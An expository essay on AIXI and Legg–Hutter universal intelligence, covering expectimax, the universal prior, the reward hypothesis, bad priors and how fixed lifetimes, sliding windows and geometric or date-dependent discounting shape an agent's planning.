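# Fixed-Horizon Reward Maximisation as a Model of Universal Intelligence, and the Problem of Modelling an Agent Together with Its Objective

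## The fixed-lifetime agent and the measure of universal intelligence

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that can learn to act well in environments they know nothing about beforehand. Its central object is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives a stream of numbers called rewards and chooses its actions to maximise their expected sum. No computer can run it, because choosing each action involves a calculation over every possible program. AIXI instead serves as a definition of what a fully general reward-maximising agent would do with unlimited computation.

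Hutter and Shane Legg later turned the same equations into a numerical measure of intelligence that applies, in principle, to any system that takes in and puts out signals. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) starts from an informal definition distilled from psychologists' writings: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter had to choose a mathematical counterpart for each noun in that sentence, and most of the later disputes stem from those choices.

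### The loop of actions and percepts

In the theory, an agent and an environment take turns. At step $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each possible next action, for every history. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and action.

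*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a guessing game. A player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an agent can learn this by keeping count of the results.

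The game is easy in one respect, because a guess has no effect on later rounds and making the best immediate bet each round is therefore also the best policy overall. In chess, by contrast, if the reward comes only with a win at the end, a player who looks one move ahead has no basis for choosing a move.

### Choosing actions when the environment is known

Suppose that the agent knows the environment's probabilities (write $\mu$ for them) and will run for exactly $m$ steps, its lifetime. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the best agent in this setting as the one with the highest expected total reward $r_1 + \dots + r_m$. Expectimax is the method for finding its actions, and it works backwards from the end. At the last step the agent compares expected immediate rewards. One step earlier it adds, to each possible reward, the value of the best it could do from there.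 The value of a history $h$ just before step $k$ is therefore

$$V_k(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{o,r}\mu(o,r\mid h,a)\,\bigl(r+V_{k+1}(h,a,o,r)\bigr),\qquad V_{m+1}=0.$$

The maximum is taken over actions, the sum averages over the percepts that might follow, and the condition on the right sets the value of everything after step $m$ to zero.

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why an agent benefits from looking ahead. A variant with an element of chance and a lifetime of two steps illustrates the full calculation. The agent starts at the bottom, where resting gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Climbing gives 0, and at the top the agent sees whether the slide is dry (probability 0.8) or wet (0.2). It can then slide down, for a reward of 1 if the slide is dry and 0 if wet, or climb back down the ladder, for a reward of 0.2 in either case.

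| First action | Reward now | What the agent then sees | Best second action | Reward then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.3 | Nothing new | Rest | 0.3 |
| Climb | 0 | Dry slide (0.8) | Slide | 1 |
| Climb | 0 | Wet slide (0.2) | Ladder | 0.2 |

Resting first is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Climbing first is worth 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the agent climbs, although resting has the larger immediate reward. Maximum and sum must alternate because the agent makes its second choice after it has seen the slide. If it had committed to sliding from the start, it could expect only 0.8.

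The agent's best action also depends on its lifetime. With $m=1$, the agent rests. With $m=2$, an agent still at the bottom at step 2 also rests, because the ride down would come after the sum ends. With a fixed lifetime, the planning window shrinks as the end approaches.

Hutter claims no novelty for this part. If $m$ and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and $\mu$ is known and computable, a machine could in principle work through the whole tree. Aside from computability, he keeps $m$ finite because the total reward may not converge as the lifetime grows without bound.

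### The universal prior and AIXI

Real agents do not know $\mu$. A Bayesian agent instead takes a weighted average over a set of candidate environments, which requires choosing the candidates and their weights. To choose them, Hutter extended a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. He included every environment that a computer program could generate, and gave more weight to those with shorter programs.

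The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The answer 10 is marked correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

Let $U$ be a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and let $\ell(q)$ be the length of program $q$ in bits. The universal prior gives $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some programs run forever without producing a next percept, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, and Hutter treats the shortfall as acceptable and correctable.

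AIXI is what results when the universal prior takes the place of $\mu$ in expectimax. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice at step $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The weights of these programs add up to the weight of that course of events. The bracket holds the total reward from the current step $k$ to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax again, over all the actions the agent might still take and all the percepts that might follow. The "arg max" returns the action that achieves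 the largest value, rather than the value itself.

The formula has no separate term for learning. The percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so the last sum excludes any program that would have produced different ones. In the slide example, suppose two programs remain, one with a dry slide and one with a wet slide, and the second is two bits longer. Their weights are in the ratio four to one, which gives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 that the earlier agent was assumed to know. If the agent climbs and sees water, the sum no longer includes the dry-slide program. The candidate programs can all be deterministic, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

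Once the sets of actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$ are fixed, the formula determines every action AIXI will take. An actual program can only compute successively better approximations, with no general way to tell when it has reached AIXI's actions.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

AIXI is a single agent, and a measure of intelligence has to score all the others too. For a policy $\pi$, Legg and Hutter take its expected total reward in each environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, and add these values up with simpler environments counting for more:

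$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that describes it. $K$ depends on the universal machine used, but switching machines raises it by at most the length of a translating program, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. $K$ is uncomputable, so $\Upsilon$ defines intelligence but does not provide a test for it.

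The set $E$ contains every computable environment that is reward-summable, meaning that its total reward over the infinite future never exceeds 1. Without such a bound, the total could be infinite. Discounting later rewards would also keep the total finite, but in its usual form it adds a free parameter, and Legg and Hutter wanted the preference between early and late rewards to be part of the model. With reward-summable environments, each environment's reward schedule determines that preference. In their version of the slide, resting at step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and sliding down gives $2^{-k}$, so the available rewards halve at every step. Even so, an agent that alternates between climbing and sliding collects more than five times as much reward as one that rests for ever.

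The measure gives some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one environment of small weight and badly nearly everywhere else, so it scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation. AIXI ranks first by definition, because Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. Its first place is therefore no independent evidence that the definition captures intelligence. This version of AIXI differs slightly from the one in the formula above in that it has no lifetime $m$, because the bound on total reward already keeps the sum finite.

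### Three senses of "universal"

A model could be universal over environments, over objectives or over time, and success in one of these is no evidence for the others.

AIXI's claim to universality is strongest for environments. Its prior includes every computable environment, and Legg and Hutter note that no law of standard physics is known to fall outside this class. But including an environment in the prior doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well in it. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 1 leads to full reward forever and action 0 to none, and in the other the two are reversed. Any agent that must choose without knowing which environment it is in does as badly as possible in one of them. So "universal" here means that the agent rules out no computable environment beforehand, which is weaker than succeeding in all of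 them.

The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but whoever designs the environment decides what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter compare this with training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get treats, but in a broad sense it is to perform whatever trick the trainer has in mind. The model can therefore cover any objective that somebody can express as a bounded reward signal and deliver through the percepts. Neither formula has a symbol for an objective that belongs to the agent itself and that the agent might revise.

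The claim is weakest for time. Legg and Hutter themselves argue that no limited horizon is enough, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer draws level at step 640 and leads from then on, so which agent is better depends on the choice of $m$. Hutter calls the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI and discusses several other ways of weighting the future, each with its own difficulties.

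### What the model fixes from outside

The reward channel is one such thing. Reward reaches the agent already computed, as part of the percept. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that humans do this interpreting internally. Touching something hot, for example, hurts because of how people are built. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment. They include that system in the environment for convenience, and they keep it outside the agent's control because an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless.

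The designer also sets the horizon. Hutter observes that people seldom know an agent's lifetime in advance, since how long they are willing to run it often depends on how good its outputs are. This is awkward for a model with a fixed $m$, because the lifetime then depends partly on the agent's own behaviour.

The agent's code is out of reach as well. In Hutter's construction the agent and the environment are two Turing machines with two tapes in common, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Nothing that happens in the environment can damage the agent's memory or rewrite its program, and no action of the agent can do so either. A model of this kind, in which the agent's computation takes place outside the environment, is a dualistic model. (AIXI could not appear inside any of the environments it considers in any case, since they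 are computable and it is not.)

Last, the model guarantees that the agent keeps running, because the formula requires an action at every step up to $m$, whatever the percepts have been. Hutter mentions a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat and gets zero reward from then on. In the equations, death means that the agent stops receiving rewards but keeps choosing actions.

Because of these omissions, critics argue that an agent that maximises reward over a set span, with everything else fixed from outside, is a limited model of universal intelligence, however many environments it covers. They also argue that modelling an agent that must survive, and must preserve or change its own objective, requires different mathematics. The first claim could still hold if the second proved wrong because the missing pieces fit into the existing equations as further details of the environment.

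These claims have drawn five responses. Defenders say the model is sufficient because whatever matters to success already shows up in the reward. Milder critics would keep the reward but change how the model weights time. Some would measure an agent's success by its survival. Others reject any objective that exists before the agent, and hold that goals form together with the agent that pursues them. The most radical proposal is to stop separating the two Turing machines and to model the agent's code, memory and computation as parts of the world it acts on.

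## The case that maximising reward over a fixed lifetime is enough

Defenders of the model start from Hutter's claim that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. He lists survival among those facets and says the biological goal of animals and humans is to survive and spread. If he is right, a theory of reward maximisation needs no separate account of creativity, language or survival, because each is either the goal or a means to it.

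He supports the claim with four worked cases: sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning from examples. He states each problem in its usual form, restates it as a reward problem, and argues that the two versions agree when the agent knows the environment. These cases prove little about goals in general. Most of the support for the claim comes from a more general construction, which takes one line of algebra.

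### Paying out any score at the last step

Let $u$ be any computable function that gives a score between 0 and 1 to every complete history of $m$ steps. Take an environment $\mu$ and build a second one that sends the same observations, pays nothing before step $m$, and then pays the score of the whole history:

$$r_1=\dots=r_{m-1}=0,\quad r_m=u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\mathbb{E}[r_1+\dots+r_m]=\mathbb{E}[u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)].$$

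The equality holds for every policy, so a policy that maximises expected reward in the second environment also maximises expected score in the first. If the score has a range other than 0 to 1, it can be rescaled without changing which policy is best, because there are finitely many histories of length $m$ and the score therefore has a largest and a smallest value. The second environment is computable because $\mu$ and $u$ are, so AIXI's prior includes it. However, the environment's program has to contain $u$ and $m$, so AIXI starts with less weight on complicated objectives than on simple ones.

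Suppose a courier robot should visit each of five offices exactly once. No single visit is good or bad by itself. The environment records the visits and, at step $m$, gives a reward of 1 if the robot has succeeded and 0 otherwise.

AIXI will not necessarily do well at an objective just because it can be stated this way. AIXI does not know $u$ beforehand, so if its only informative reward comes at the last step, it learns what the objective was too late to act on it. Even feedback at every step may not be enough. Hutter describes a class of environments in which one output out of a very large number $N$ earns reward and all the others earn nothing. Whatever order the agent tries the outputs in, the class contains an environment where it fails $N-1$ times before it finds the right one.

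A designer can help the agent by spreading the reward over its lifetime. If $u_k$ is a provisional score after $k$ steps, with $u_0=0$ and $u_m=u$, then the rewards $r_k=u_k-u_{k-1}$ add up to $u$. Some of these rewards may be negative, but adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all non-negative and raises every policy's total by the same amount. The agent still needs to plan, and Hutter notes that a chess agent that earns reward for the pieces on the board plays very badly if it looks only one reward ahead.

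The construction doesn't cover every objective, because $u$ depends only on the history. Suppose the objective is that a distant forest stays alive, and no camera image or report from it ever reaches the agent. A world with the forest and a world without it can produce the same history, in which case $u$ must give them the same score. A defender could reply that the environment in Hutter's construction has a private work tape, so the program that generates the percepts could look up the state of the forest and set the reward accordingly. This is mathematically correct, but in practice somebody has to measure the forest and send the result through the reward channel, and the agent then maximises the result it receives.

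The history also omits the agent's own code. Two programs that choose the same action after every history produce the same histories, so no $u$ can favour one over the other, or credit an agent for reaching step $m$ with its program unaltered. No $u$ can score an endless goal either, such as keeping a lamp lit for ever.

### Goals that no score can express

The construction assumes that the goal is a score and that only its expected value matters. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which extends this assumption to all goals. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) set out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They say that their result neither affirms nor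 refutes Sutton's claim.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an approach in which a goal is a preference relation over trajectories, which are complete records of states and actions. Most of the conditions are the standard axioms for preferences between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a goal violates any of these axioms, no score has an expected value that ranks all gambles in the same order as the goal.

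| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | A council values an old theatre and a new clinic, and has no ranking between them |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Three people rank three options by majority vote, and the votes go round in a circle |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | A factory puts safety first, so that no output makes up for any added chance of an injury |
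| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged | A parent with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either |

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the same boundary, saying that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. The council's goal involves incomparability, and the factory's involves incommensurability.

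The coin-toss failure can be repaired. The toss is an event in the history, so a score can assign its highest value to histories in which the parent tossed first, which removes the conflict with independence. The same repair does not work for the council, because any $u$ has to assign a number to the theatre and a number to the clinic, and any two numbers can be ranked.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield one number for a whole history. Bowling and colleagues add one axiom to cover Sutton's running sum of rewards. If each step's reward depends only on that step, and a history is worth its first reward plus a fixed fraction of the value of the rest, then the first step cannot affect how the possible continuations rank. The original axioms allow goals that break this rule, such as pressing the same button tomorrow as today, so a further axiom is needed.

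A Markov reward depends on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can capture. It also gives efficient algorithms that detect these cases and construct the reward function when one exists. AIXI avoids this limit because its environments may compute a reward from the entire history, so the button goal is another $u$.

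Bowling and colleagues apply their conditions both to an agent's own goals and to a designer's goals for it. This helps the defenders, since an agent whose own preferences meet the conditions can fit the model even if nobody sends it rewards. But the conditions apply to one preference ordering at a time and do not cover what happens when an agent replaces that ordering with another.

### Whether the lifetime matters

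Every score so far has needed a number $m$. Hutter, who calls the horizon AIXI's only significant arbitrary choice, is undecided about how much it matters. One possibility he considers is that it hardly matters at all, provided that $m$ is large and has a short description. His example is $m=2^{2^{16}}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The agent he has in mind would live for something like $2^{32}$ steps, or about four billion. (The short description matters because a designer who could pick every digit of $m$ could tune it to the task.)

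In some worlds, the exact horizon clearly doesn't matter once it is long enough. Suppose an agent plays one game of chess after another, each in a fixed slot of $l$ steps, and nothing carries over between games. Its best move then depends only on the current game, so any two horizons of at least $l$ steps lead to the same choice. Hutter points out that much practical problem-solving has this repetitive form, although he considers it too restrictive to cover all of AI.

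Hutter's own counterexample is an agent that can take $l$ consecutive days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1, after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unrewarded work. With a lifetime $m$ of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. On day 11, the first agent is on holiday and the second is still working. Lengthening the lifetime further delays the holiday again, so in this example $m$ continues to affect what the agent does however large it gets. Hutter leaves open whether such cases are a curiosity or the horizon will prove to be a central problem for planning in general.

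### Time preference inside the environment

Legg and Hutter's measure $\Upsilon$ avoids choosing a single lifetime, because each of its reward-summable environments has its own schedule of rewards. These environments include a version of every fixed-lifetime task. If the task gives a reward $r'_k$ between 0 and 1 at each step, the environment can give $r'_k/m$ up to step $m$ and nothing after. More generally, it can give $w_kr'_k$ for any computable weights $w_k$ that add up to at most 1. The set therefore contains the same task with a lifetime of ten steps, with a lifetime of a million, and with rewards that fade gradually. $\Upsilon$ adds up an agent's results over all of these versions and gives more weight to those with simpler schedules. An agent that plans well over 100 steps but no further loses points on versions where the rewards come later. The complaint that intelligence should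 not depend on one set interval is therefore fair against the AIXI formula with $m$ in it, but it does not apply directly to $\Upsilon$.

The bound on total reward has its own drawbacks. If non-negative rewards can never sum to more than 1, the reward still to come must shrink towards zero, so every environment eventually reaches a point after which there is almost nothing left to gain. This excludes any environment in which each year matters as much as the last, for ever. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the criticism that the universe has no such bound. They say that one simple way to impose it is to discount the rewards geometrically or harmonically (two standard rules for making later rewards count for less). This brings discounting back, although as a property of each environment rather than of the measure.

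The balance between short and long schedules still depends on the choice of reference machine $U$, because schedules with shorter programs count for more and $U$ determines which programs are short.

### Pareto optimality and bad priors

The model can express a very wide range of tasks, but its defenders also need AIXI to be good at them. Hutter's guarantee is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This holds because AIXI maximises a weighted sum of its values in all environments, and every weight is positive. A policy that matched AIXI everywhere and beat it somewhere would have a larger sum, which is impossible. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. He also reports a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which rules out trading small losses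 in a few environments for large gains in many.

Hutter later co-wrote the most damaging reply, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Informally, suppose policy B is meant to improve on policy A. The two must act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 per step to an agent that acts as A does and 0 to an agent that acts as B does. B does worse there, so it does not improve on A in every environment. The argument works even if A ignores its percepts and always takes the same action.

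Only the weighted average remains, and it depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to Kolmogorov complexity and to the number of mistakes a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter construct two bad priors to show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

The indifference prior applies to agents with a fixed lifetime $m$. If the possible actions are 0 and 1, the new machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask, flips the agent's action at every step where the mask has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on the result. All $2^m$ masks carry equal weight. When $m=1$, half the weight is on programs that leave the action unchanged and half on programs that flip it, so both actions lead to the same mixture of percepts. The same cancellation happens for any $m$, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's actions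 depend only on how it breaks ties.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however poor. It assigns a very high probability to the agent going to "hell", where the reward is always 0, if it departs from that policy. Suppose this probability is 95% and following the policy is worth 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Departing from it is then worth at most 0.05, since even perfect rewards would come only in the remaining 5% of cases. AIXI therefore stays with the policy and never sees any evidence against the hell hypothesis. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

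If one measures intelligence with a different universal prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the one behind the indifference prior unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The result also fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. But excluding contrived machines requires a definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter report that none is in sight.

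Part of the original case still holds. For any given machine, AIXI has the highest average reward under that machine's prior. It learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes, and adding an exploration component can lessen the harm from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but that it is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine.

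### The model in 2026

The model's main use today is as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, considers how AI might develop once it reaches human level. It places human-level AI and superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, on a single scale of Legg–Hutter intelligence with AIXI at the top. The report uses the score to give its looser definitions some formal grounding and does not take it literally.

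The model's founders assume that the objective is expected cumulative reward, averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, but they now leave the time weighting open. They do not assume a fixed lifetime, so somebody has to specify a time horizon or a discounting scheme. For tasks without a finite length, they say that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution.

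They also claim the upper bound only for the average under this prior. They note that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant, but concede that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. It isn't obvious that this would correct a dogmatic prior about what happens if this particular agent departs from its policy.

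AIXI plans with models of its environment, whereas most practical reinforcement learning does without them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adds to the family an agent called AIQI, which has no such model. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward over the next $H$ steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. It learns by comparing its past predictions with the total reward it received in the $H$ steps after each action.

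Kim and Lee's objective is the geometrically discounted return

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and AIQI estimates it from the next $H$ rewards. With $\gamma=0.95$, the first 90 steps carry just over 99% of the weight. The window moves forward with the agent, so this too is different from a fixed lifetime.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin $\varepsilon$, AIQI's parameters can be set so that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet this standard for margins below 1/4. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the candidate predictors must include the correct one for AIQI's own behaviour. This condition is circular because that behaviour depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy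 it with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares AIQI with the best that any agent could do from the history AIQI has already reached. Suppose AIQI has ten actions, one of them fatal, and $\tau$ is 1 in 100. Even if it never chooses the fatal action deliberately, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it at random at each step, and about a 37% chance of still being alive after 1,000 steps. In the model, every policy earns zero reward after death, so a dead AIQI counts as optimal.

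## What changes when future rewards are weighted differently

An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps earns a reward of 0.5 per step for routine work. At step 1,000 it receives an offer of 0.51 for that step, on condition that a crusher destroys it at step 1,001. The agent accepts because its formula gives no value to anything after step 1,000. It gains 0.01, but if its owner would have kept it running for another 1,000 steps, it loses 500 units of reward.

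One step earlier, the agent would have refused the same offer, since destruction at step 1,000 would have reduced its reward by 0.5. With a lifetime of 1,001 steps, it would have refused at step 1,000 too. Whether the agent accepts destruction therefore depends on a number that a designer picked, possibly without much thought.

The mildest critics of the model see this as a fault in the time weighting alone. They keep the reward signal, the expected sum and the universal prior, and look for better weights. (Much of this work comes from Hutter himself and his colleagues.) Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to the reward at step $t$. The agent then maximises the expected value of

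$$\sum_{t\ge k} d^{k}_t\,r_t .$$

With a fixed lifetime, $d^k_t$ is 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards, whatever the current step is.

### A window that moves with the agent

One fix is to have the agent always look the same number of steps ahead. With a sliding window of 100 steps, an agent destroyed at the next step would always lose 99 steps of work, worth 49.5 units of reward, so it never accepts the crusher for an extra 0.01. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth use such a window.

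Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a simple game in which planning over a moving window of fixed length fails. The agent earns nothing until it stops, and if it stops at step $k$ it receives a single payment of $1-1/k$. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps waits until step 100 and collects 0.99. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 for stopping at step 2 with 2/3 for stopping at step 3, and waits. At step 3 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always intends to stop at the next step, never does, and earns nothing. An agent with a longer window plans to stop further ahead, but it never stops either.

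### When plans stay the same

The waiting agent's trouble is that it keeps revising its plan although it has learned nothing new. An agent is time-consistent if the mere passing of time never gives it a reason to change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a set of weights has this property in every environment exactly when, for each step $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

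$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

The agent may rescale all its weights as it ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future steps must stay fixed. Rescaling multiplies every plan's value by the same number, so the best plan does not change. If a ratio does change, one can always build an environment in which the agent reverses its choice between a smaller reward at the earlier step and a larger one at the later step.

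Many people reverse their choices in this way. They prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Economists often describe this behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, which can reproduce the reversal. Suppose a person divides each sum by one plus the delay in days. At the start, \$110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, and \$100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2. Thirty days later, the \$110 is worth 55 and the \$100 is worth 100.

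A fixed lifetime passes Lattimore and Hutter's test with $\alpha_k=1$, since its weights never change. A two-step window fails because steps 2 and 3 have weights 1 and 0 when seen from step 1, but 1 and 1 when seen from step 2, and no single factor turns the first pair into the second. Time consistency therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the fixed lifetime. The agent that accepted the crusher's offer was time-consistent, because at step 1 it would have planned to accept any such offer at step 1,000.

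Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose weights change only slightly from step to step loses little, as measured by its original weights, so rounding errors cannot cause large losses. They also suspect that inconsistent weights rarely cause serious trouble in game-playing programs, because few strategic games reward delay the way the stopping game does.

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for it by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can either take 3 at step 2 (the impatient option) or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3 (the patient option). At step 1, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so it values finishing at 8, continuing with the impatient option at 5, and continuing with the patient option at 9. At step 2, its weights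 for steps 2 and 3 become 3 and 1, so it values the impatient option at 9 and the patient option at 6. A naive agent therefore continues, expecting to be patient, but then chooses the impatient option and gets a total worth only 5 by its step 1 weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at step 1, because it values that at 8.

This matters for the larger dispute because reward maximisation can describe this change of objective without new equations. But the case is narrow, since the rewards stay the same, only their weighting by time changes, and the agent has to know all its future weights in advance. Even then, the game may have several solutions that earn different rewards, which Lattimore and Hutter give as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

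### Geometric discounting

A designer may still want weights that depend only on the delay, so that no particular date is special. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only such scheme that is time-consistent. Time consistency requires that moving forward by one step multiply every weight by the same constant, so each weight must be a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before.

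With $\gamma=0.99$, the current step and everything after it have a combined weight of $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$ times that of the current step. Hutter calls this total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the time scale. If this agent is crushed at the next step, it loses the equivalent of 49.5 units of present reward, the same as with the 100-step window, and it refuses the offer whatever the date. In the stopping game, its best choices are to stop at step 10 or step 11, which are equally good, so it collects about 0.9. One common justification for these weights is that $\gamma$ is the chance of surviving each step and the agent doesn't care about anything after its death.

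Geometric discounting therefore removes both the special last step and the endless postponement, but the designer must again choose an arbitrary number, now $\gamma$ instead of $m$. Even $\gamma = 0.99$ can fall short. Suppose the agent can either keep receiving 0.5 per step, or work without reward for $n$ steps and then receive 1 per step for ever. The second plan has the higher discounted value only if $0.99^n > 1/2$, so the agent will do 68 steps of unrewarded work to double its reward permanently, but not 69.

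The agent also accepts the crusher again if it comes late enough. If the agent gets an extra 0.01 now and the crusher arrives $n$ steps later, it loses $50\times0.99^n$, which is less than 0.01 once $n$ reaches 848. This agent accepts destruction that is enough steps away, whereas the agent with a fixed lifetime would accept it after a certain date.

Raising $\gamma$ extends how far ahead the agent looks but does not remove the limit. If the agent raises $\gamma$ as it gets older, it becomes time-inconsistent, because the ratios between future weights change. Hutter notes that letting $\gamma$ approach 1 to avoid choosing a value can produce a limiting policy that performs very poorly.

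### Longer horizons with age

Weights can also depend on the date instead of the delay, which lets an agent look further ahead as it gets older while remaining time-consistent. The harmonic weights $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ have an infinite sum, so Hutter uses weights that fall slightly faster, such as $t^{-(1+\varepsilon)}$ for small positive $\varepsilon$.

The arithmetic is easiest with the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$. From step $k$ onwards they add up to $1/k$, and half of that sum remains after another $k$ steps. An agent at step 100 therefore looks about 100 steps ahead, and an agent at step 10,000 looks about 10,000 ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged $k$ years seldom plan further than the next $k$ years. The agent also needs a longer delay before the crusher as time goes on if it is to accept it for an extra 0.01. The delay must be more than 99 steps at step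 1 and more than 504,900 at step 100.

These weights have no global time scale, but the horizon still depends on the exponent. For $t^{-(1+\varepsilon)}$, Hutter gives the horizon as roughly $2^{1/\varepsilon}-1$ times the agent's age, which is equal to its age for $\varepsilon=1$ and 1,023 times its age for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The agent's age also depends on when the count started, so resetting the clock to step 1 would make an experienced agent short-sighted again.

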